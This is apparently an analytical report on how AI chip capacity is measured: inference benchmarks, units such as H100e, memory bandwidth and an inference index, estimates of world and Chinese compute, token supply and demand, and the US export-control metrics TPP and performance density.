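In SemiAnalysis' InferenceX runs, the MI355X's throughput on Qwen3.5 rose from 192 to 3,660 tokens per second per chip between February and May 2026, on the same hardware. Those figures apply at 40 tokens per second per user, and the gain was much smaller at other per-user speeds.

| Tokens/s per user | February, tokens/s per chip | May, tokens/s per chip | Ratio |
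|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,259 | 4,861 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 859 | 4,449 | 5.2 |
| 35 | 612 | 4,114 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 192 | 3,660 | 19 |
| 50 | out of reach | 2,959 | – |

The February software could barely reach 40 tokens per second per user, even with only four users on eight chips. The ratio of 19 at that speed therefore compares the end of the old curve with the middle of the new one. At 50 tokens per second the ratio would be infinite, because the February software could not run that fast. The fourfold gain at 20 tokens per second is a fairer summary for operators concerned mainly with cost.

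SemiAnalysis credits most of the improvement to three pieces of new code for AMD chips. These reportedly raised overall throughput by 4.6%, 30% and 1.9%, which multiply to a factor of only 1.4, although engineers measured them under different conditions. Much of the rest probably came from splitting the model over two or four chips instead of eight, which reduces the time each chip spends exchanging data.

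A larger speedup can simply reflect a slower starting point. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports that throughput on that model rose 110-fold in 26 days, from 20 to 2,256 tokens per second per chip. The first result came the day after the model's release, when the software had only just begun to work and users received 2.4 tokens per second.

Some gains come from fixing a single fault. AMD's serving engine, ATOM, used to discard most of the caches it could have reused on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After a fix, the share of input it took from the cache in an AgentX run rose from 5.6% to 96.45%, so the chips had to process about a twenty-seventh as much input. Neither a specification sheet nor a test with random single-turn requests could have revealed the problem.

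Software can also change a ranking within days. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that the MI355X matched the B200 on performance per dollar for DeepSeek-V4-Pro until 21 August 2026, when improvements to the serving software vLLM put the B200 ahead. A published ranking of two similar chips is therefore reliable only for the date of the test.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño and the choice of denominator

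Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip, designed with Broadcom for inference. It has 15.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, almost twice as much as a GB300, but slightly less 4-bit arithmetic throughput. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip delivers 1.5 to 1.9 times as much peak throughput per kilowatt as Nvidia's Blackwell chips on three open models.

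OpenAI divided each result by the chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Multiplying the results by these ratings gives throughput per chip, which reverses the ranking on two of the three models. On DeepSeek-R1, a GB300 processes about 16,500 tokens per second and a Jalapeño about 13,700.

A third option is all-in power, which includes each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the data centre, such as CPUs, networking and cooling. SemiAnalysis uses such estimates in its comparisons. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* gives all-in figures of 1.18 kilowatts for Jalapeño and 2.55 kilowatts for the GB300.

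Nvidia's chips also ran without multi-token prediction in the main comparison. Operators commonly use this feature, a form of speculative decoding with a built-in guessing module, but Jalapeño's software didn't support it yet. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), OpenAI also showed a DeepSeek-R1 comparison with the feature switched on for the GB300 only. The table gives Jalapeño's peak throughput relative to the Nvidia chip under each setting.

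| Peak throughput | GPT-OSS 120B, GB200 | Kimi K2.5, GB300 | DeepSeek-R1, GB300 | DeepSeek-R1, GB300 with multi-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per chip | 1.11 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Per kilowatt, rated chip power | 1.90 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Per kilowatt, all-in power | – | 1.66 | 1.80 | 1.6 |

TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* puts the GB300's lead per chip at 20–25%, close to the 20% and 30% that these figures imply. Using all-in power instead of rated power would widen Jalapeño's advantage for the same runs, not narrow it as Tom's Hardware says, because the GB300's all-in power is 2.16 times Jalapeño's, while its rated power is only twice Jalapeño's.

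Using measured chip power might narrow the gap. OpenAI says Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts for long in these tests. If the GB300 drew 940 watts, as it apparently did in AA-AgentPerf, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek-R1 would be about 1.4 times. The two power figures come from different workloads, so this is only a rough check.

Multi-token prediction raised the GB300's peak throughput by only about 11%. This agrees with the earlier calculation that speculative decoding helps little once arithmetic is the limit. OpenAI expects the feature to make Jalapeño's answers three to five times as fast at the same efficiency. That may be right for small batches, but the chip's peak throughput will probably rise much less.

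OpenAI's most dramatic figure is Jalapeño's 104-fold lead over the GB300 on DeepSeek-R1, measured at 169 tokens per second per user. At that speed, the highest the GB300 reached without multi-token prediction, the GB300 processed 118 tokens per second per kilowatt and Jalapeño processed 12,258. As with the MI355X, the comparison sets a chip at its top speed against Jalapeño in the middle of its range. The difference matters to a company that wants to sell very fast answers, since Jalapeño reached 700 tokens per second for a single user. The table is a better guide for most other purposes.

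Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers, and the tests included no AgentX runs. They also argue that Blackwell is the wrong chip to compare with Jalapeño. Jalapeño uses the same generation of memory as Nvidia's Vera Rubin, which is already reaching customers, while most of Jalapeño's production will come in late 2027. Jalapeño without multi-token prediction still produced more output per megawatt than Vera Rubin did with it in early results, and about as much per dollar.

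The right denominator depends on what limits the buyer. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI has the money for more chips but lacks the electricity to run them, so it makes sense for the company to measure throughput per watt. An analyst who knows how many chips a country has imported needs throughput per chip, and by that measure the GB300 is ahead on the two larger models.

### Turning a benchmark into a unit for whole fleets

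The conversion itself is simple. An analyst picks a model, a workload and a speed $v$, and replaces peak operations in the H100e formula with measured throughput:

$$\text{H100s by measured throughput} = \sum_i n_i \, \frac{T_i(v)}{T_{\text{H100}}(v)}$$

The number of agents per chip can take the place of $T$. Suppose one company has 100,000 H200s and another has 10,000 GB300s. Measured in H100e, the first company has four times as much capacity as the second (100,000 compared with 25,000). But based on the AA-AgentPerf results at 30 tokens per second, the second could serve 575,000 agents with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about four times as many as the first company's 140,000.

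Estimating serving capacity from a site's electrical power takes more care. NVIDIA suggests using agents per megawatt to plan data centres, but its figure covers chip power only. For a 100-megawatt site full of GB300s, that figure gives 6.1 million agents. At 2.55 kilowatts per chip all-in, the site has room for about 39,000 chips, which could serve 2.3 million agents.

The biggest obstacle is the lack of results for some of the most important chips. InferenceX doesn't list the H20 or any Huawei Ascend chip, and the first AA-AgentPerf results cover only Nvidia and AMD. SemiAnalysis' *Articles* includes an analysis of inference traces from Huawei's 950DT, but no standard InferenceX result. An analyst could use Ant Group's H20 tests, but these used different prompts and speeds from any public H100 result. The missing results matter most for China, where H20 and Ascend chips make up much of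 the stock.

Even when a chip has benchmark results, they depend on how well the software is tuned, so the analyst has to decide which results to use. The MI355X performs considerably better with AMD's ATOM engine than with vLLM, and on Kimi K3 it even beat a GB300 rack on performance per dollar over part of the curve. But Quilici and colleagues report that most AI labs don't want to use ATOM because it lacks many features. The ATOM result is therefore the better estimate of what the chip could do, while the vLLM result is the better estimate of what its owners get today. Old chips, by contrast, do poorly on new models such as Kimi K3 partly because of a lack of tuning.

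The models used in benchmarks also change, and SemiAnalysis has already dropped GLM-5.1 from its main results because newer versions replaced it. Statisticians who compile price indices have the same problem when old products leave the shops, and they link the old series to the new one over a period when both exist. Linking works only if the ratios between chips stay similar, but the MI355X's lead over the H200 went from a factor of less than 2 on one Kimi model to more than 100 on the next. The analyst would also have to use software versions from a fixed date, or the estimate of the world's capacity would jump whenever engineers fixed a performance bug.

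The largest AI companies don't run the public software. OpenAI serves models on Jalapeño with a private engine called Teacup, and outsiders don't know the size or design of the models it sells. SemiAnalysis uses DeepSeek's models to stand in for OpenAI's, and Kimi K3 for Anthropic's largest, based on guesses about their size and structure. For companies that tune their software to their own models, public results on the same chips are probably closer to a lower limit on capacity than a central estimate.

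## How the choice of unit changes estimates of world and Chinese capacity

Benchmarks cover too few chips to measure whole fleets, so estimates of world and national capacity still rely on chip specifications. These estimates depend heavily on the unit. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew by a factor of 2.6 measured in 8-bit operations, but by a factor of 4.6 measured in Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index (IPI). Replacing the H100e can roughly halve America's estimated lead over China or nearly double it, depending on the replacement.

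### World growth from mid-2025 to mid-2026

Li found that an average H100e in mid-2026 could serve about 1.8 times as many agent requests as one in mid-2025 (4.6 divided by 2.6). Blackwell chips account for most of the difference, because they have about 2.7 times as much inference capacity per H100e as other chips. By mid-2026 they made up 73% of the world total measured by IPI and 50% measured by arithmetic.

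The quarterly sales estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* put Blackwell at about 27% of the world's arithmetic by mid-2025. If the factor of 2.7 applied in both years, Blackwell's rise from 27% to 50% a year later would lift growth from 2.6 to only about 3.3. The rest must come from newer chips, both within Blackwell and outside it. The B300 and GB300 made up about 16% of Blackwell's arithmetic in mid-2025, but a year later they supplied 64% of its inference capacity. Google's TPU v7, which first shipped in the third quarter of 2025, supplied 14% of the world's inference capacity by mid-2026, more than half of the capacity outside Blackwell.

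The growth estimate of 4.6 has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the range reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies shipped. It doesn't cover errors in the scores, such as the GB300's shortfall on Kimi K3. If every Blackwell chip fell short by half and no other chip fell short, growth would be about 3.9, which is below the range but still well above 2.6.

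Epoch AI expects growth to slow, for two reasons. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity can't keep growing 4.6-fold a year if additions grow only 3.3-fold. The index also rose much more from Hopper to Blackwell, by a factor of 8, than it does in the next step, by a factor of about 2.2.

Arithmetic capacity has grown at a steadier rate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, almost the same rate as the total stock. If sales of both inference and arithmetic capacity kept growing at their recent rates, the ratio of inference to arithmetic capacity would grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year instead of 1.8.

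Limited supply may slow both. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's suppliers can support only about 70% growth next year, less than customers want.

### How many tokens the Blackwell chips could produce

A growth rate doesn't show whether there is enough capacity. To find out, Epoch AI's Emberson and Sevilla multiplied their earlier estimate for one rack by the number of racks in the world. They counted 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips at the end of 2025, or 48,000 racks if every chip is in a rack. These racks could produce between 0.5 billion and 20 billion output tokens per second when serving Kimi K2.6.

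| Input tokens per request | Output tokens/s | Input and output tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | about 160 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | about 65 billion |

Output falls by a factor of 40 from the first row to the last, while total tokens processed, in the last column, fall by a factor of less than three. Each request produces 1,000 output tokens regardless of prompt length, so most of the drop in output comes from the chips processing more prompt tokens for each output token. The rest comes from the extra attention arithmetic that long prompts need.

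The bottom figure depends heavily on the assumption that all 128,000 input tokens are new, but agents mostly resend cached text. At the efficiencies Emberson and Sevilla fitted to benchmarks, a request with entirely new input takes 92 milliseconds, which reproduces their estimate of 0.5 billion tokens per second. If all but 1,000 of the input tokens are cached, the request takes 26 milliseconds and the estimate rises to nearly 2 billion tokens per second, provided the caches stay in HBM and speculative decoding keeps the answers fast enough.

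The top figure of 20 billion output tokens per second may be too high. SemiAnalysis' results seem to imply that a rack produces only about 100,000 output tokens per second on short requests. At that rate, the world's Blackwell racks would produce 5 billion per second.

The figure in every row would be lower for a larger model. By the article's guess, OpenAI sold GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, at about twice its serving cost, and Moonshot sold Kimi K2.6 close to cost. GPT-5.5's price per output token was 7.5 times Kimi K2.6's, so if both guesses are right, it was almost four times as expensive to serve. The range for a model that expensive to serve would be roughly 0.13 to 5 billion.

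The estimate also covers only Blackwell chips, which had about 40% of the world's arithmetic capacity at the time. Extending it to all chips requires choosing a unit. Scaling by H100e would give a world capacity of 50 billion output tokens per second on short requests. If Blackwell chips can do 2.7 times as much inference per H100e as other chips, they had about 64% of the world's inference capacity, and the world total is closer to 31 billion.

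### Whether demand exceeds supply

Emberson and Sevilla compare this supply with several rough indicators of demand. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, probably including input. At eight input tokens for every output token, that is about 130 million output tokens per second. The research firm Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion per second.

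If Exponential View's figure also includes input tokens, it should be compared with the last column of the table. The Blackwell chips could then have processed all the tokens with 3–8% of their capacity. The article compares total tokens with output tokens, so it reaches the more cautious conclusion that the chips could handle the load at short and medium context lengths.

Its other approach starts from software engineers, the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day at 25 input tokens for each output token. Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens at Kimi K2.6's prices. About 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers used AI daily in 2025. Together, those daily users would need about 0.2 billion output tokens per second at Meta's average, or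 4 billion at Apple's limit.

The upper end is a ceiling rather than an estimate of current demand, because it would require 14 million engineers to spend $300 each a day, or more than $4 billion in total. Both ends assume prompts of about 25,000 tokens, so the comparable supply figure is the 6 billion in the middle row. According to the article, Blackwell chips would struggle to meet this demand at 128,000 tokens of context, but an engineer with a fixed budget would get fewer output tokens from such long prompts.

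The case for a coming shortage therefore depends mainly on growth. Google's and Exponential View's token counts were both growing about tenfold a year, whereas Emberson and Sevilla modelled supply as growing 3.4 times a year, the growth rate of arithmetic capacity. At those rates, demand of 4 billion would overtake a supply of 6 billion in about five months, and demand of 0.2 billion would do so in just over three years. If supply grew 4.6 times a year, as the IPI did, it would take about six months and more than four years, respectively. The uncertainty about current demand affects these estimates much more than the choice of unit does.

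Newer figures suggest that demand has kept rising quickly. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* quotes a Chinese government spokesperson who said in July that the country used several hundred trillion tokens a day. Even 300 trillion a day would be 3.5 billion per second, not far below Exponential View's earlier figure for the whole world. But some of those tokens surely came from models much smaller than Kimi K2.6, and a small model can produce many more tokens on the same chips.

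### What a million H20s are worth

The choice of unit changes the estimated size of the H20 fleet about eightfold. Analysts cited by Reuters estimated that Nvidia shipped about one million H20s in 2024, and Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 963,000. A million H20s equal 150,000 H100s by operations per second and 1.19 million by memory bandwidth.

| Work | One H20, in H100s | A million H20s, in H100s |
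|---|---|---|
| Training or prefill, at equal utilisation | 0.15 | 150,000 |
| Decode of DeepSeek's models, measured on busy servers | 0.26–0.39 | 260,000–390,000 |
| Decode of Kimi K2.6 with 262,000 cached tokens | 0.36 | 360,000 |
| Decode of Qwen3 MoE 235B with 768 users | 0.97 | 970,000 |
| Decode for a few users at a time | 1.19 | 1,190,000 |

A fleet used to summarise new documents or train models falls near the top of the table, while one used for fast chat with a few users per server falls near the bottom. Models with DeepSeek-style attention move a fleet towards the low end even during decode.

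The answer can fall outside the range given by the two units. In the earlier Llama 3 70B example, a single H20 was worth 2.7 H100s, though a fleet owner would rarely see that advantage.

Prices give a rough independent check. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 an H20 sold for about $12,200 and an H100 or H200 for about $28,200. The ratio of those prices, 0.43, is close to the middle of the table's range. However, Chinese companies couldn't legally buy an H100, so the H20's price also reflects their lack of alternatives.

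### Estimates of China's stock

Published estimates of China's capacity differ in what they include and how they count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that Chinese companies obtained by any route. Its total was about 2.7 million H100e, including rented access to Western clouds, according to a second ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. The second article instead estimates how much computing China's AI work requires and reaches about 2.8 million H100e.

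The close match is weaker support than it looks. The demand-side estimate involves much more guesswork, as its author admits, and converting workloads into H100s requires assuming how much of their peak speed the chips achieve. A different assumption would have changed the total even if the number of chips were the same.

Chinese officials measure computing capacity in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations per second. The country had 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an earlier official total in 16-bit operations. If the 2026 total also counts 16-bit operations, it equals 2.6 million H100s, and dividing it by the H100's 8-bit speed would wrongly give 1.3 million.

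ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a much higher figure from the Institute for Progress, which estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100e in 2026, about a million of them rented abroad, and will have 8.8 million in 2027.

Converting these totals to bandwidth requires knowing the mix of chips, which none of them gives. Epoch AI's sales estimates give the mix through the end of 2025 for Huawei's Ascends and the chips that Nvidia designed for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds a median estimate of 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips. The next table assumes that smuggled chips have about as much bandwidth per H100e as an H100. The 910B's bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second comes from Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025).

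| Chips in China, end of 2025 | Number | H100e | Bandwidth-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 1,500,000 | 220,000 | 1,790,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 500,000 | 620,000 |
| Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 210,000 | 290,000 |
| H800 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| A800 | 120,000 | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Smuggled chips | unknown | 660,000 | 660,000 |
| Total | | 1,750,000 | 3,550,000 |

The table omits about 35,000 H100e of chips from the Chinese designer Cambricon. H20s make up 13% of the total by operations and half by bandwidth. The H20 accounts for almost all of the difference between the two totals.

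The same adjustment converts ChinaTalk's range of 2.5–2.8 million H100e to 4.3–4.6 million bandwidth-equivalents. It counts the H20s and Ascends by bandwidth and everything else one for one.

Uncertainty about the number of chips is about as large. The 90% range for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, which alone would put the table's first total between 1.4 and 2.7 million. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, and SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000.

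### How the mix of chips changes the US–China ratio

Tao cites an estimate that in 2025 the United States had about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%, a lead of nearly five to one. The sales data imply a smaller Chinese share, about 9% of roughly 20 million H100e. But the effect of changing the unit doesn't depend on which starting ratio is right:

$$\text{ratio in new unit} = \text{ratio in H100e} \times \frac{\text{US value per H100e}}{\text{Chinese value per H100e}}$$

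The Chinese chips in the table have the bandwidth of 2.0 H100s per H100e, while the rest of the world's chips average just under 1. If America's mix of chips is close to that average, its lead over China shrinks from five to one in H100e to about 2.4 to one in bandwidth.

H20s cause nearly all of this change. For each percentage point of China's H100e that comes from H20s instead of chips like the H100, the Chinese value per H100e rises by 0.07. A percentage point of Ascends adds only about 0.003, because an Ascend's ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic is close to the H100's.

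Ascends affect the ratio more through their performance. Blablová and Rahman cite a test by DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, below its H100e rating of 0.77. At 0.6 each, China's 910Cs would be worth 390,000 H100s instead of 500,000. Poor software could lower that further on models that Huawei's engineers haven't tuned.

A total based on the IPI would instead probably increase America's estimated lead over China. Suppose Blackwell chips provide half of America's arithmetic capacity, the same share as worldwide in mid-2026, and China has none. If China's chips score the same on the index as the average non-Blackwell chip, a lead of five to one becomes about nine to one. Assuming China has no Blackwells is too strong, since smugglers have probably brought some in and Chinese companies rent others abroad, but the direction of the change seems right. In the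 long-context Kimi K2.6 example, even the H20 has less inference capacity per H100e than a GB300, at about 1.7 times an H200's compared with the GB300's score of 3.2.

Bandwidth and the IPI give different estimates because the IPI also accounts for Blackwell's closely linked racks and 4-bit arithmetic. A country with many H20s therefore looks strong at small-batch decode but weak at serving very large models to many agents.

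### The case for arithmetic as the single measure

ChinaTalk defends operations per second mainly by comparing it with a much worse unit, the number of chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that China makes at least 60% of the world's mainstream chips, a category that includes the chips in cars and washing machines. This comparison gives little evidence about whether operations or bandwidth is the better unit, and the same article says that memory limits most inference.

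A better argument for the H100e is that neither alternative is reliably more accurate. China's share measured in H100e falls between the bandwidth and IPI estimates. On the busy DeepSeek servers measured earlier, the H100e was closer than bandwidth to the H20's actual performance. The H100e also needs only one published specification per chip, so the total doesn't change when an analyst picks a new reference model or a different response speed.

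Arithmetic is also the better guide to training. The Institute for Progress puts America's lead in training compute at about 16 to one, and no amount of H20 bandwidth would reduce it much. Emberson and Sevilla give a reason to use arithmetic for inference too: the slower-growing resource eventually sets the limit, and on current trends that is arithmetic. In their model, inference capacity grew at close to the same rate as arithmetic for both short and long requests.

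A forecast reported by 24 часа puts inference at 85% of China's AI computing capacity by 2030. If most of that work were decode with small batches, a measure based on arithmetic would miss much of what the chips can do. The 4.6-fold growth in the IPI also shows that the H100e can miss a large change in serving capacity even without an unusual chip like the H20.

The H20 distorts estimates of Chinese capacity less over time. Epoch AI's data show hardly any H20 sales after the middle of 2025, so H20s make up a shrinking share of China's chips. If the other chips have about one bandwidth-equivalent per H100e, China's average falls from 2.0 at the end of 2025 to 1.4 for the 4.6 million H100e of 2026, and to 1.2 for the 8.8 million forecast for 2027.

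After that, the H100e could start to overrate China's inference capacity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei can't get enough HBM. Epoch also says that part of that output relies on lower-bandwidth memory. A chip with this memory generates text more slowly but has the same H100e rating.

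## How laws measure compute

US export controls rely mainly on a measure of arithmetic speed close to the H100e, and since 2025 officials have also used memory bandwidth for some purposes. The European Union and California regulate AI models instead of chips, and count the operations used to train a model, regardless of the hardware's speed.

### Total Processing Performance and performance density

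The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, rates chips by their Total Processing Performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \max_b \,(b \times P_b)$$

Here $P_b$ is the chip's peak dense speed on numbers of $b$ bits, in trillions of operations per second. An H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368. An H100's is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit speeds give almost the same results, because they are about half as high and are multiplied by 16 instead of 8.

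| | 8-bit operations/s, trillions | 4-bit operations/s, trillions | TPP | TPP relative to the H100 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | none | 2,368 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A100 | 624 | none | 4,992 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| H100, H200 | 1,979 | none | 15,832 | 1 | 1 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | none | 20,920 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GB200 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| GB300 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

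Like the H100e, TPP therefore does not measure memory or links. The two measures differ only for chips like the GB300, whose 4-bit speed is more than twice its 8-bit speed. This is why the Institute for Progress, which follows the export rules' method, counts a B300 as 3.8 H100s.

The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor die in square millimetres. BIS introduced it after its first limit failed. Under the rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence for China only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia avoided the limit with the H800, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower links.

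In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition on links. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* explains that performance density was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. If a company divided the H100 into seven chips, each with a seventh of the arithmetic units and silicon, each chip would have a TPP of only 2,262. Its performance density would still be 19.4, the same as the H100's and far above the new limit of 5.92.

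### How the H20 fit under the 2023 limits

For data-centre chips, the 2023 rule created two levels of control.

| Level | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence required | 4,800 or more | any |
| Licence required | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notification first | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Notification first | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 |

The lower level covered chips that stay below the main limits but defeat the purpose of the rule. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* calls this a "gray zone." Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping these chips, and BIS could restrict them later.

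The H20 avoids even the gray zone. Its TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is 9% below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia kept the density low by using a large die of about 814 square millimetres and disabling most of its arithmetic capacity. With the same TPP on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the H20 would have entered the gray zone, so the density limit pushed Nvidia towards a large die with little active arithmetic capacity.

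Neither limit applied to memory or links, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100 and the H100's full link speed. The H20 is unusual as an inference chip largely because American officials had limited the kind of performance that matters most for training.

### From arithmetic to memory

The first controls on memory, issued by BIS in December 2024, covered HBM stacks. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* says that earlier controls had covered only the logic side of AI hardware. The new rule made it harder for Chinese companies to buy HBM for their own accelerators. But it excluded stacks already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still ship the H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM.

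BIS closed that gap for the H20 four months later. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the US government required a licence to export the H20 to China, along with any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The H20's arithmetic performance had not changed. Officials justified the requirement by the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. They did not cite the H20's value for inference, although its memory and interconnect bandwidth are what make it good at inference.

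The requirement was vague as a technical standard. It used one product, the H20, as the benchmark and gave no formula for "a combination", so a company whose chip had 90% of the H20's memory bandwidth and faster links couldn't have worked out whether it needed a licence.

The requirement didn't keep the H20 out of China for long. In July 2025, Nvidia announced that US officials had assured it they would grant licences. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* likewise puts the H20's clearance about half a year before the H200's. Officials changed how they treated applications without any new finding about memory. Sales still hardly recovered, because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip.

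On 8 December 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government. BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026, and this time it published a number for memory bandwidth.

### What the January 2026 rule permits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. HBM is a type of DRAM. Exporters still need a licence to sell the H200, though news reports often describe the rule as allowing those sales. The bureau previously presumed that it would deny licence applications for these chips, and now it decides each one on its merits.

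The more lenient treatment covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial if the chips would go to China from a third country or change owners inside China, or if a Chinese company wants them for a data centre abroad. It also presumes denial for other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

Applicants must show that the exports won't delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. They must also rule out military users, describe the buyer's security, and list any remote users in China and six other countries. An independent American laboratory must test chips from every shipment, and the testing must take place on US territory. Most of these chips are made in Asia, so they have to enter the United States on the way to China, which lets the government collect the 25%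 as an import tariff.

EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* shows that the tariff uses the same two measures, but in bands instead of limits. One band covers chips with a TPP from 14,000 to 17,500 and a DRAM bandwidth of more than 4,000 gigabytes per second. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the tariff applies to the H200 and not the H100 because only the H200 meets the bandwidth condition.

For exports, a chip has to be below both limits, so it qualifies if

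$$\max\left(\frac{\text{TPP}}{21{,}000},\; \frac{\beta}{6{,}500}\right) < 1$$

where $\beta$ is its DRAM bandwidth in gigabytes per second. The next table applies this test to several chips. The half GB200 is hypothetical: one of the GB200's two processor dies, with half of its memory.

| Chip | TPP, share of limit | DRAM bandwidth, share of limit | Below both |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 11% | 62% | yes |
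| H100 | 75% | 52% | yes |
| H200 | 75% | 74% | yes |
| MI325X | 99.6% | 92% | yes |
| B30A, as expected | 143% | 62% | no |
| Half a GB200 | 95% | 62% | yes |
| GB200 | 190% | 123% | no |
| Groq 3 | 47% | 0% | yes |

The MI325X is so close to the first limit that BIS almost certainly set that limit with the chip in mind. TPP alone already excludes every existing Nvidia chip that exceeds the second limit, but the second limit would matter for a future chip with an H20's arithmetic throughput and a GB200's memory. Such a chip would be excellent at small-batch decode and have a TPP of only 2,368.

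The B30A, the reduced Blackwell chip that the Institute for Progress analysed, fails only because of its fast 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, its TPP would be about 20,000. Half a GB200 has the same 8-bit speed but a lower 4-bit speed, and it passes. For a model with 4-bit weights, half a GB200 would have 2.5 times the H100's arithmetic speed, since the H100 has to do the same work in 8 bits. TPP reflects only part of this gain because it gives a 4-bit operation half the weight of an 8-bit one.

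The Groq 3 passes the second test by definition. BIS counts only bandwidth to DRAM, whether HBM or the GDDR memory used in graphics cards. The Groq 3 keeps models in SRAM on the chip, so BIS does not count its 150 terabytes per second of on-chip bandwidth.

A further condition in the rule's summary would exclude such cases, because it limits the rule to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it on 15 January 2026. Nvidia announced the Groq 3 in March, and half a GB200 is not sold as a separate product. However, the condition appears only in the explanatory part of the document, not in the amended regulations, so it is unclear how firmly it would bind BIS.

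Exporters must also tell BIS a chip's memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth, and the laboratory checks both, but neither has a limit. A qualifying chip could therefore have twice the H200's memory or work in a 72-chip rack, two of the features that most increase the GB300's serving capacity.

A separate condition caps the total TPP of the chips exported to China and Macau at half the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers since its launch. With a single type of chip, TPP cancels out, so the condition allows one chip to be exported there for every two shipped to American customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the condition as a limit on the quantity shipped.

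The policy still appears to be in force, but few of the chips it allows are in use in China. In May 2026, Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, and that none had received any. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) cites records released by a House committee, covering December 2025 to May 2026, that list more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips as "Approved, not shipped". If all were H200s, they would add more than 879,000 H100e, about half of the 1.75 million estimated for China at the end of 2025.

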